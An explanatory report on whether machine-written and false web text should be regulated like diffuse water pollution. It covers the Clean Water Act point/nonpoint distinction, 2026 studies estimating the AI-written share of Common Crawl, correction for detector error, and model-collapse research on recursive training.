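# Regulating synthetic and false web content as diffuse pollution of AI training data

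## What is the data commons, and why call some web content pollution?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text that AI developers copy from the public web. This text is part of the data commons, the openly reachable web text and media that anyone can collect to train AI models. Models have written a growing share of the text in the commons since text generators became widely available in 2022, and some people also publish material there to mislead. A number of researchers and lawyers call this contamination or pollution. The comparison matters because governments have regulated smoke and sewage for half a century, through permits, charges, liability rules and cleanup funds, and might regulate web content in similar ways. Whether these methods would help depends on how content from a web page ends up in a model and on what counts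 as the pollutant.

### From a web page to a trained model

Suppose an amateur grower publishes a page about pruning apple trees. Automated programs called crawlers find new pages by following links from pages they already hold, and before long one of them saves a copy of this page. Search engines and AI companies run crawlers, as does Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away regular snapshots of billions of pages. A bulk collection of pages gathered this way is called a crawl.

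Website owners can object to crawling in a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that should stay away. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana et al., 2025) points out that the file identifies crawlers by name, but some crawlers give false names, and a name may not reveal what the operator wants the page for. A site that tries to block AI developers can also block researchers and web archives.

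The saved copy is mostly computer code, and a curation pipeline has to turn it into text worth training on. Extraction software strips out the menus, adverts and cookie notices and keeps the article. A language classifier groups it with other English pages. The page then goes through quality filters. Some are crude rules, such as dropping pages that have very few words or repeat the same line many times. Others are small models that score how closely a page resembles a reference collection such as an encyclopedia. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, since one press release may appear on thousands of sites. The order of these steps varies between developers, who usually discard most of a crawl.

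What survives goes into the pretraining corpus, often alongside books, code and licensed material. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to lower the average error over all $T$ tokens:

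$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to $x_t$, the token that came next. The formula has no term for whether a sentence is true or who wrote it. Roughly, a claim's weight grows with how often it appears in the corpus.

The standard filters do not supply the missing check, because they favour fluent, well-formed prose, which language models readily produce. Noroozian and colleagues observe the same problem in open archives, where machine-written text often looks convincing despite errors of fact and sourcing. Developers can add detectors for such text, but Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, rate the existing methods as not very effective. Removing material later is also difficult. Noroozian and colleagues see no effective way to remove what a model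 has learned from every copy once its weights are public.

### Synthetic and false are different properties

Synthetic content is text or media that an AI model has generated or substantially edited, whether true or false. Deliberately false content is material that people or machines publish to mislead readers or models. The first term describes origin, while the second describes truth and purpose. Both people and AI models produce true content and false content. The examples below are invented but ordinary.

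| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **From a model** | A museum publishes an accurate machine translation of its catalogue | A travel site posts hundreds of chatbot-written reviews of hotels that nobody there has visited |
| **From a person** | A nurse correctly answers a forum question about wound care | A campaigner invents a medical study and writes it up as news |

Both false examples are deliberate, but much false content is accidental. For example, a volunteer might paste a chatbot's answer into an online encyclopedia without noticing that one of its references does not exist. This adds synthetic, false content without any intent to deceive. The training formula is the same for accidental and deliberate falsehoods. Intent still matters because courts often consider it, and because someone who means to mislead can study the filters and write text that evades them.

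The top left cell is the hardest to reconcile with the pollution comparison. Noroozian and colleagues list translation and better catalogue records among the ways generative AI could benefit shared knowledge. A rule against all synthetic content would apply to the museum as well as the travel site.

### Commons, externalities and runoff

A commons is a resource that many people can use and no single user controls, such as a pasture, a fishery or a river. The usual worry is overuse. In *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons*, the law professor Dennis Hirsch applies this worry to the trust that internet users place in companies. Each firm exploits as much of that trust as it can, while all firms share the damage, so the trust may collapse like an overfished stock. Text is not used up in this way, since a web page on apple trees is still there after a thousand crawlers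 have copied it. The data commons is harmed mostly by what people put into it, so it is more like a river that takes in waste than an overgrazed field.

The "digital commons" of Noroozian and colleagues is narrower than the data commons. It covers works in the public domain or under free licences, plus the volunteers, archives and museums that look after them. The data commons also includes, for example, a copyrighted newspaper article that anyone can open.

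An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others and is not reflected in the price the actor pays. For example, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, pays for the servers that web crawlers use, while the crawlers' operators get the data. According to foundation figures cited by Noroozian and colleagues, crawlers accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic in April 2025, and bandwidth for multimedia downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024. Pollution is an externality whose cost reaches others through damage to something they share, which is not true of this example or of most externalities.

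How hard it is to control pollution depends a great deal on how it arrives. The US Clean Water Act of 1972 reflects this by forbidding anyone to discharge pollutants from a "point source" into the country's waters without a permit. The permit limits what the holder may discharge, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *NPDES Permit Basics*. A point source is "any discernible, confined and discrete conveyance", such as a pipe, a ditch, a ship or a large feedlot. The statutory text covers the outlets of factories and power stations, and the New Mexico Environment Department (2024) includes public sewage works and paper mills among its examples. Everything else is a nonpoint or diffuse source, one of many small, scattered origins whose individual contributions are costly to measure. EPA's *Basic Information about Nonpoint Source (NPS) Pollution* lists, among others, fertilizer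 from fields and gardens, oil from streets and bacteria from faulty septic tanks. An inspector can put a meter on a pipe, but when rain washes fertilizer off several hundred farms into a river, nobody can tell which farm it came from.

The legal distinction between point and diffuse pollution does not quite match the physical one, however. The act explicitly excludes farm stormwater and irrigation return flows, and the Federal Judicial Center says the exclusion covers even tile drains, which are pipes under fields. Congress added a permit exemption for irrigation water in 1977 and left such discharges to the states, as Judge Sanchez recounts in the appeals court opinion *P.C.F.F.A. v. Nickels*. Tom Jorling, a Senate committee lawyer who worked on the original act, has said he and a colleague could not find the right "vehicle" for diffuse pollution. States must identify such pollution and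 draw up practices to reduce it, but they do not necessarily have to carry out those practices, according to E&E News' *Pollution still flows through Clean Water Act loophole*.

For *Clean Water Act* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed state officials about 191 long-established pollution targets for particular waters. The officials reported that 83% of these had met their goals for point sources, but only 20% had met their goals for diffuse sources. *GAO Report Recommends Clean Water Act Regulate Farm Discharges* (2014), from the Water Environment Federation, reports GAO's estimate that repairing the waters damaged by diffuse pollution would take more than 1,000 years at past rates of funding and restoration. GAO asked Congress to reconsider its largely voluntary approach to diffuse pollution. Congress had taken no action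 by April 2017, and GAO closed the item.

Survey results for rivers are slightly more mixed. EPA's *National Rivers and Streams Assessment* sampled 1,851 randomly selected sites in 2018 and 2019. It found 47% of river and stream miles in poor biological condition, based on the insects, worms and snails on the bottom, with 42% rated poor for phosphorus and 44% for nitrogen. The survey shows only associations, but EPA's *Nonpoint Source* page on agriculture lists farm runoff as the leading cause of water quality problems in rivers and streams. The share of miles rated poor for phosphorus had fallen by 18 percentage points since the 2013–14 survey. Nitrogen had not improved, and Walling and Phillis (2024), in *Latest EPA assessment shows almost no improvement*, trace the nitrogen mainly to farm chemicals. GAO's *Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (2012) credits federally funded voluntary projects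 with helping to restore more than 350 water bodies since 2000.

Missing permits may not explain the whole gap between 83% and 20%, because diffuse pollution is also physically harder to control. The survey cannot separate the two explanations, though GAO leans towards permits, stressing that EPA has no direct authority to make landowners act. The Chesapeake Bay gives some idea of the physical difficulty. Easton, Stephenson and colleagues (2025), in *The nonpoint source challenge*, blame diffuse pollution for most of the failure to meet the bay's targets. They point to the difficulty of changing behaviour through voluntary programmes, but also to nutrients left in the ground from earlier years, which a permit would not remove, long delays before any measure shows an effect, and farm practices that may work less well than planners assumed.

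Most web publishing resembles runoff from farm fields. Millions of people and small sites post text, each adds very little, and a crawl mixes it all together. But a handful of companies own the best-known text generators, much as a few factories make the fertilizer that many farmers spread. The Clean Water Act regulates what a fertilizer factory discharges through its drains, but not most of what happens to the fertilizer after it leaves the factory.

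### What earlier writers meant by pollution

Lawyers were comparing information with the environment long before anyone trained a chatbot, but they were concerned with different harms. In *A Politics of Intellectual Property: Environmentalism for the Net?*, Boyle (1997) worried that expanding copyright and patent rights were shrinking the public domain, the stock of material that anyone may reuse. Boyle thought two ideas had given the early environmental movement its force. Ecology showed that living systems are connected in unpredictable ways, and welfare economics showed that markets let people ignore costs they impose on others. Boyle compared acid rain to a law that extends copyright on works whose copyright has already run out. In both cases, a few well-organised parties gain, while the losses are spread across so many people that hardly anyone has a reason to fight.

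The harm to Boyle's commons comes from restricted access, not bad content, and the remedy is to keep more material open. Boyle also limited the claim: "I am comparing the form of the problems rather than their seriousness." The same limit is worth keeping for training data, because a similarity in form doesn't show how much harm there is.

Hirsch applied the comparison to privacy in *Protecting the Inner Environment* (2006), which likens the information economy's effect on personal privacy to the smokestack economy's effect on the environment. The injured parties are the people whose data companies collect. A companion chapter, *Is Privacy Regulation the Environmental Law of the Information Age?* (2006), argues that rigid "command-and-control" rules suit fast-changing businesses badly and prefers more flexible methods. One of these was an emission fee on spam, the early proposal closest to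 a charge on unwanted content. Later, Hirsch's *The Glass House Effect* (2013) compared data breaches to oil spills, and Froomkin's *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* proposed that anyone planning mass surveillance in public spaces should first publish something like an environmental impact statement.

The fullest version is *Data Pollution* by Omri Ben-Shahar, which circulated as a 2018 draft and appeared in a journal in 2019. The article is about the social harm of collecting and misusing *personal* data, not about contaminated training data, and the polluting data may be perfectly accurate. Its leading case is Facebook, whose user data helped political groups aim false advertisements at voters around the 2016 US election. Ben-Shahar argues that most of the damage fell on the election and on everyone who lives with its outcome, so adding up the injuries to the users whose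 data was involved misses it. Hirsch and Froomkin had also written about externalities, but they located the harm in lost privacy, whereas Ben-Shahar locates it in damage to the public.

This shift explains why Ben-Shahar expects private law to fail. A person who falls ill near a factory struggles to prove which emission caused the illness, and a victim of data misuse has the same difficulty. Contracts do not help, since the company and its customer have no reason to bargain over harm to third parties. The article therefore adapts three public tools: limits on what firms may collect, a tax on data collection, and liability for data spills, backed by compulsory insurance. Ben-Shahar acknowledges that the limits reduce the benefits of data along with the harms and can stifle innovation. The reasoning about scattered victims and untraceable causes applies reasonably well to web text, but the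 account of the harm does not, because a leaked medical record does damage by being true and reaching the wrong people, not by being false.

Writers began to treat the content itself as the pollutant only after 2022. Open Future's *We need frameworks that balance sharing and consent* (2023) warned that generative models might "dilute" the commons with low-quality synthetic material. Burden and colleagues use the word "contamination", and are mainly concerned with model collapse, the degradation of models trained over successive generations on the output of earlier models. (Machine-learning researchers were already using "contamination" for something unrelated, the leak of test questions into training data, which inflates a model's scores.) Burden and colleagues compare text from before 2022 to low-background steel, which was made before the first nuclear explosions and became essential for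 some sensitive instruments. They think such text may also become a scarce input, and would like a trusted body to hold and share it.

The steel comparison is useful but has two limits. A laboratory can measure the radioactivity of steel, but a page's date stamp is easy to change, as Burden and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also defines purity by origin alone, so a hoax typed by a person in 2015 counts as uncontaminated, while the museum's accurate translation from 2024 does not. For anyone concerned about both falsehood and machine authorship, these are separate pollutants, and a store of old text would protect only against machine authorship.

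### What the comparison has to show

Web content's resemblance to pollution is not enough to justify regulating anyone. Three conditions must also hold, as they do for nitrogen in rivers.

The pollution has to be measurable, at least in total. EPA cannot trace each farm's nitrogen, but its crews can measure how much nitrogen is in a water sample. Someone has to be able to measure how much synthetic and false content is in a web crawl.

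Web content should be called pollution only if it does real damage. Streams need some phosphorus, and only too much of it harms them. Similarly, finding synthetic or false text in a corpus proves little until someone shows how it affects the models trained on it.

The costs must also fall on others. If the developers who produce the text are the ones whose models get worse, and they can filter it out cheaply, then bad data is an ordinary business expense and they already have good reason to deal with it.

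## How much of the web is written by machines, and where is it?

In 2022 the European police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Measurements published in 2026 are far lower, ranging from 10% to 50%. Much of this spread arises because some researchers counted every page in a crawl while others counted only new pages, and because they disagreed about how much help from a model makes a page synthetic. They all relied on detectors, programs that judge from the wording whether a model wrote a text, and detectors make mistakes.

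### What the researchers counted

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the broadest count, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages, in every language, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Because detectors are unreliable on short text, they kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words. They estimate that 23.6% of such pages in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%) contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share was low before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

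For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. An open detector, Open Pangram, scored each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the team counted pages that scored at least 0.2. In July 2026, 10% of pages met this threshold. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% did. However, only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

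Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new sites. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to sample 10,000 addresses that the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, had just saved for the first time, with no more than one per site. They took the longest paragraph from each page, discarded any that were under 100 words or not in English, and ran the rest through Pangram v3, a commercial detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of the new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Sampling one page per site gives a plumber's homepage the same weight as a national newspaper, so this figure is weighted towards small sites.

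In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite ran 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl through three commercial detectors and averaged the results. It found that models had written most of the text in about half of new articles, a share that has hardly changed since early 2025. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites, using 15 pages from each. Sites where models had written most of the prose made up 2.0% of those first archived in late 2022 and 20.9% of those first archived in early 2026.

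| Study | What the percentage is a share of | Languages | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, August 2026 | All | Open Pangram, Binoculars | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages, July 2026 | English | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release | English | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Sites first archived around mid-2025 | English | Pangram v3 | about 35% |
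| Graphite | Articles published in early 2026 | English | Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks | 49.9% |
| He and Govindan | Sites first archived in early 2026 | English | Binoculars | at least 20.9% |

### Why the answers differ

The synthetic share of the pages an AI developer collects can be much lower than the synthetic share of new pages, because a crawl also includes older pages that are still online, such as pages from 2010 that no chatbot could have written. Suppose a crawl starts with no synthetic text. Each year a random fifth of its pages disappear and new ones replace them, and models write half of the new ones. The synthetic share of the crawl is then 10% after one year, 18% after two and 24% after three.

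The yearly gain shrinks in this example, from 10 points to 8 to 6, but Visokay and colleagues found that it nearly doubled at about the time Graphite's share of new articles went flat. Both findings can be true because Graphite looked only at articles and listicles, while a crawl also includes company sites, product pages and much else, where AI use may still be spreading.

The gap between 23.6% and Pew's 10% widens when only English pages are compared. Pew sampled only English pages, and Visokay and colleagues find synthetic text on 32.8% of English-only pages, against 17.0% of pages with no English. Part of the gap comes from the pages that each team left out. About 42% of Common Crawl's captures fail the 500-character test, and Pew mentions no such cut in its methodology. Visokay and colleagues estimate that without the cut, the detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. Pew's 10%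 lies below that range, although they write that the range brackets it.

The rest may come from how strictly each team set the same detector. On pages from before ChatGPT, Open Pangram wrongly flagged about 1% of Pew's sample but 4.5% of the English-only pages in the larger study. A looser setting flags more human text and more machine text.

The two figures of 35% don't clearly confirm each other, though Pew Research Center compares them. Pew's dated pages went up between late 2022 and July 2026, while the sites in the Internet Archive study were new in 2025. Both teams also used detectors from the same company, Pangram, as did Visokay and colleagues. (Pangram gave research credits to the Visokay and Dolezal teams, who say it had no part in the research decisions.) Better support for the overall rise comes from Graphite's other two detectors, which show a similar trend, and from He and Govindan,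 who used a detector that works on a different principle.

### Correcting for detector error

A detector can go wrong in two ways. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone. The pages it flags are a mixture of true and false alarms:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true share} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true share})$$

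Solving for the true share gives

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 10% of a crawl. The true share of machine-written pages is then (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.79, or about 11.4%. In a crawl of 10,000 pages, 1,139 would be machine-written. The detector would catch 911 of them and wrongly flag 89 of the 8,861 human pages, for a total of 1,000 flags, which matches the 10% flagged.

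Small changes in these error rates can greatly change the estimate. If specificity were 0.95, the same 10% flagged would mean a true share of only 6.7%, because the detector would flag 5% of purely human text. If sensitivity were 0.363 and specificity 0.99, the true share would be 25.5%. Visokay and colleagues measured that sensitivity for Open Pangram on machine-written text in languages other than English. A team that reports only the flagged share, as Pew did, in effect assumes that false positives and false negatives cancel out.

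Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms by running the detectors on 30 web crawls from before 2022. The web held almost no machine-written text then, so they treated nearly every flag as a mistake. As a check, they ran Pangram's newer commercial detector on 20,100 of these pages, and it flagged two. Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody has a set of ordinary web pages known to be machine-written, so they used test collections instead. In one widely used collection, Open Pangram caught 72% of fully machine-written English text.

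Error rates also varied by type of page. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages but 28.5% of the old bilingual ones, and its false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. A single correction for the whole web would therefore be wrong for nearly every type of page, so the team grouped pages by language, length, domain ending and position in the web's network of links. They estimated the true share of machine-written pages in each group, then weighted the groups by their number of pages.

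The real uncertainty is wider than the interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. Among the team's many refits of its statistical model, those that let detector errors shift once after 2021 and let the true share change over time gave 22.3% to 24.2%. But in a small pilot that let the false alarm rate drift from one crawl to the next, the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%. The web data alone cannot show whether a rise in flags after 2021 comes from more machine text or more mistakes on human text.

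Some outside evidence supports a real rise. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of its pages through a commercial Pangram detector, which flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT and also showed a consistent increase. A quarter of text-bearing pages is a reasonable central figure, but anyone who used it to set a charge would have to allow for an error of several percentage points.

### Small sites hold most of it

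Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the other domains linking to a domain, and split the ranking into six tiers. The top tier has only about 900 domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and 11.6% of its pages contain synthetic text, compared with 27.5% in the lowest-ranked tier. The gap is nearly as wide when they compare pages of similar length, language and domain ending.

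The two least-linked tiers contain 99% of domains and 70.5% of pages. They include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor, and the typical domain there has between 9 and 28 pages. These tiers accounted for 78.8% of the growth in synthetic text between December 2021 and August 2026. That is only slightly more than their share of pages, so the growth was spread across small sites mainly because most pages are there, and to a lesser extent because small sites adopted AI faster. An audit of American newspapers by Russell and colleagues found a similar pattern, with about 9% of articles from summer 2025 showing AI use, mostly in small local papers.

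The share of machine-written pages also varies by domain ending. It is an estimated 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org, and about 6% for both .edu and .gov. Bestvater and colleagues find lower shares but the same order, with .com at roughly ten times the rate of .edu and .gov. The share on government and university sites is low but rising too.

One owner can run many domains, so machine-written content may come from fewer sources than its resemblance to runoff from many small farms suggests. To look for shared ownership, He and Govindan checked which sites send their advertising income to the same account. They found this about twice as often among mostly machine-written sites (17.3%) as among the others (8.8%). The largest group was 18 sites on recipes, homes and lifestyle, which together had published more than 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an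 AI-generated portrait. Another 32 near-identical sites carried no advertising and linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells higher search rankings.

These groups are more like point sources of pollution than diffuse ones, since one operator could switch off hundreds of thousands of pages. But they are a minority. Only 12.2% of sites with a traceable advertising or sales-referral account shared it with another site in the sample. The true figure is probably higher, because a random sample includes only some of each owner's sites.

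Money seems to explain much of the pattern. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive on 79.6% of mostly machine-written sites in Common Crawl, compared with 59.9% of the rest. Many of the machine-written sites belong to ordinary firms, such as plumbers and clinics, that use a model to fill out a website. Others occupy abandoned addresses, such as HackySackGame.com, which displayed a placeholder page in 2013 and later offered advice about injuries. The writing on some older sites also changed. Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% had clearly more machine-like text afterwards, about fourteen times as many as expected by chance.

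He and Govindan counted only pages that had passed Dolma's quality filter, a set of rules for cleaning AI training data. This filter would therefore leave the synthetic pages they counted in a training corpus.

### Is the synthetic text worse?

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common complaints about AI text. They calculated the AI share of new sites and a measure of each supposed harm for every month, then checked whether the two moved together. A correlation of 1 would mean they moved together perfectly, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

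| Complaint | What the team measured | Correlation with AI share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Writing becomes falsely cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Facts become less reliable | Share of checked claims that evidence refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pages stop citing sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
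| Text becomes padded | How far software can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Everyone writes in one style | Overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The evidence supported only the complaints about variety and cheerfulness. A correlation over time is fairly weak evidence, since many things have changed on the web since 2022, but a direct comparison of pages supports the same conclusion. Pages that the detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. The similarity scores were tiny in both groups, 0.070 for the AI pages and 0.053 for the others, because random web pages have little in common. Some of the cheerfulness may come from who uses the tools, since businesses are over-represented among machine-written sites and write cheerfully about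 themselves whether or not they use a chatbot.

The result on factual accuracy is the most surprising, because most of the US adults in the team's survey believed AI was making the web less accurate. It is also the least certain. A model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 recruits looked for evidence on them. Each recruit covered five pages, with some overlap, so the test rests on at most 250 pages, or seven or eight a month. With only 33 months of data, a correlation must reach about a third to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate decline in accuracy.

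The scoring was also lenient. A claim counted as false only if reliable evidence contradicted it, and the extraction step left out opinions. Invented hotel reviews on a travel site would mostly have passed, because no newspaper or official record shows whether a particular guest enjoyed breakfast. The study therefore found no sign of a large fall in accuracy, but it cannot rule out a smaller one.

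These tests describe the text itself, and do not show whether less varied text harms the models that train on it.

### What the counts miss

Detectors that work on text from older models can miss text from newer ones. In September 2026 He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the latest version of Wix's AI website builder. Their method had caught nearly all of Wix's 2025 sites, but it detected none of the new ones. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The share of machine-written sites they reported dipped in late 2025, but they think this may be because the text became harder to detect, not because there was less of it. Pangram's commercial detector did detect the new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the open detector.

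The estimate of 23.6% has the same weakness, because in practice it depends mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues wanted two detectors with unrelated errors, so they added Binoculars. But Binoculars detected little on real web pages, flagging only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram had flagged.

Detectors can also miss text that a model has only lightly edited. According to *SnapJudge* (2026), Open Pangram caught 65% of passages after a model had polished them heavily, 13% after minor polishing, and 6% when the model had polished only a tenth of the sentences. It is unclear whether lightly polished text should count as synthetic. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) notes that Pangram's label for AI-assisted text applies only above a certain amount of editing, while some test collections count a document in which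 a model changed 2% of the words. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that a person may use AI for the outline, the draft or the final edit, so human and machine text can't be clearly separated.

Crawls also miss pages behind logins and most of what people post on the big social networks, and the length limits exclude single comments and reviews. Axios reported that some paywalled news sites block Common Crawl. The web as a whole may therefore contain more human writing than a crawl suggests. This matters less for training data, because a developer who relies on Common Crawl doesn't receive those articles either. None of these studies measured images, audio or video.

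None of these methods can detect falsehoods written by people, because even a perfect detector would show only whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Counting deliberately false pages would require checking their claims one at a time and then determining whether each error was intentional. The only fact-checking in these studies covered at most 250 pages and did not assess intent.

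## Does training on machine-written text damage later models?

It can, but how badly depends on what else the later models train on. Quality falls within a few generations when each model trains only on the previous model's output. Average quality declines much less if the original human text stays in the training data, although rare material can still disappear. Researchers disagree about which case is closer to the web. The most direct test would be to pretrain models on AI-written pages from a real web crawl, but nobody appears to have published one.

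### How copying loses rare cases

Suppose a corpus of 1,000 sentences contains exactly one about a rare disease. A model learns the frequencies perfectly, then writes 1,000 new sentences for the next model to train on. Each new sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about the disease, so the chance that none of them mentions it is $(999/1000)^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model learns nothing about the disease, and neither does any later model, because each one sees only its predecessor's output. If the disease does appear, it could be lost in the same way in the next round.

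Common subjects can disappear in the same way, but more slowly. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that the process must eventually end with one item repeated forever. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the time before a word vanishes is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus, so a word that appears 1,000 times should last about 100 times as long as one that appears 10 times.

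Numerical data loses its spread when each model learns from the previous model's output. Suppose a model fits a bell curve to the heights of 100 people, using their average and their variance (a measure of spread), and then generates 100 new heights for the next model. Each new sample is slightly more or less spread out than the last. These changes cancel on average, but they compound, so a rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves 96% of the starting value. With 100 heights per round, the typical variance falls by about 1% each time, to a little over a third of its original value after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks towards zero if the process continues indefinitely.

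In both examples the only source of error is random sampling, which Shumailov and colleagues consider the main one. Real models have two other sources of error. A model may be too simple to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to heights that cluster around two values. Training may also fail to find the best fit the model can represent. Each generation inherits its predecessor's errors and adds its own. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases "early" collapse. By the stage they call "late" collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data.

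### The experiment that made the claim famous

Shumailov and colleagues first circulated their argument in 2023 as *The Curse of Recursion*, and *Nature* published a revised version in July 2024. For their language model experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next model, repeating the process for nine generations.

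Shumailov and colleagues measured quality by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the average training error defined earlier. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any original text, the researchers reported that perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time, they found only minor degradation.

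The sample outputs show a clearer decline. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on church architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The later models often repeated themselves. The team tried penalising repetition, but this roughly doubled the perplexity.

Several features of the experiment probably made the decline steeper than it would be on the web. Except in the 10% condition, each generation's text replaced all the previous data. The models also wrote using beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out unusual wording even before sampling error has any effect. The 10% condition's results are encouraging but hard to compare with the others, because those models made ten passes through their data instead of five. The team expected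 the same result from pretraining larger models from scratch but did not test this, citing the energy required.

### What changes when old data stays

Older web pages can stay online after a new model comes out, and developers can keep their old crawls. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested both replacing the training data in each generation and adding to it. They experimented on several kinds of model, then explained the results using linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and is simple enough to solve exactly.

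Start with $T$ real data points, each with $d$ input variables, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the outcomes. The first fit gives coefficients $w_1 = w^* + e_1$, where $w^*$ is the truth and $e_1$ is the error caused by noise. The expected squared size of this error is

$$S = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}$$

The fitted model generates $T$ new outcomes for the same inputs, with fresh noise. A second model trained only on this batch recovers $w_1$ plus a new error $e_2$. If every generation replaces the data, then $w_n = w_{n-1} + e_n$, and the final fit is off by $e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n$. The errors are independent, so the expected squared error of the final fit is $nS$.

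If the data accumulate, the $n$th model fits all $n$ batches together, which is the same as averaging the fits to the separate batches. The first $n-1$ batches average to $w_{n-1}$, and the newest gives $w_{n-1} + e_n$. So

$$w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,w_{n-1} + (w_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

Each new error now counts for only $1/n$ as much, and its square for $1/n^2$:

$$E_{\text{replace}} = nS \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = S\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,S \approx 1.645\,S$$

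After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first-generation error if data are replaced, but only about 1.55 times if they accumulate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which each generation discards the old data but draws enough from the latest model to match the size of the accumulated dataset. Error then grows slowly but without limit, as $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, or roughly $\log n$.

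| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever larger batches | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

*Error as a multiple of the first-generation error S.*

The accumulation result is reassuring because the error stays bounded even though real data make up only a tenth of the total by the tenth generation and a hundredth by the hundredth. But the synthetic data still increase the error. Ten batches of real data would have reduced it to roughly a tenth of $S$, whereas one real batch and nine synthetic ones raise it from $S$ to 1.55 $S$. A developer who could identify the nine synthetic batches would get a lower error by discarding them.

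The proof also assumes that every generation adds the same amount of data and that the synthetic outcomes contain random errors but no new systematic ones. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis on similar simple models, Ott (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that collapse is almost certain unless the data grow fast enough or old data stay in use.

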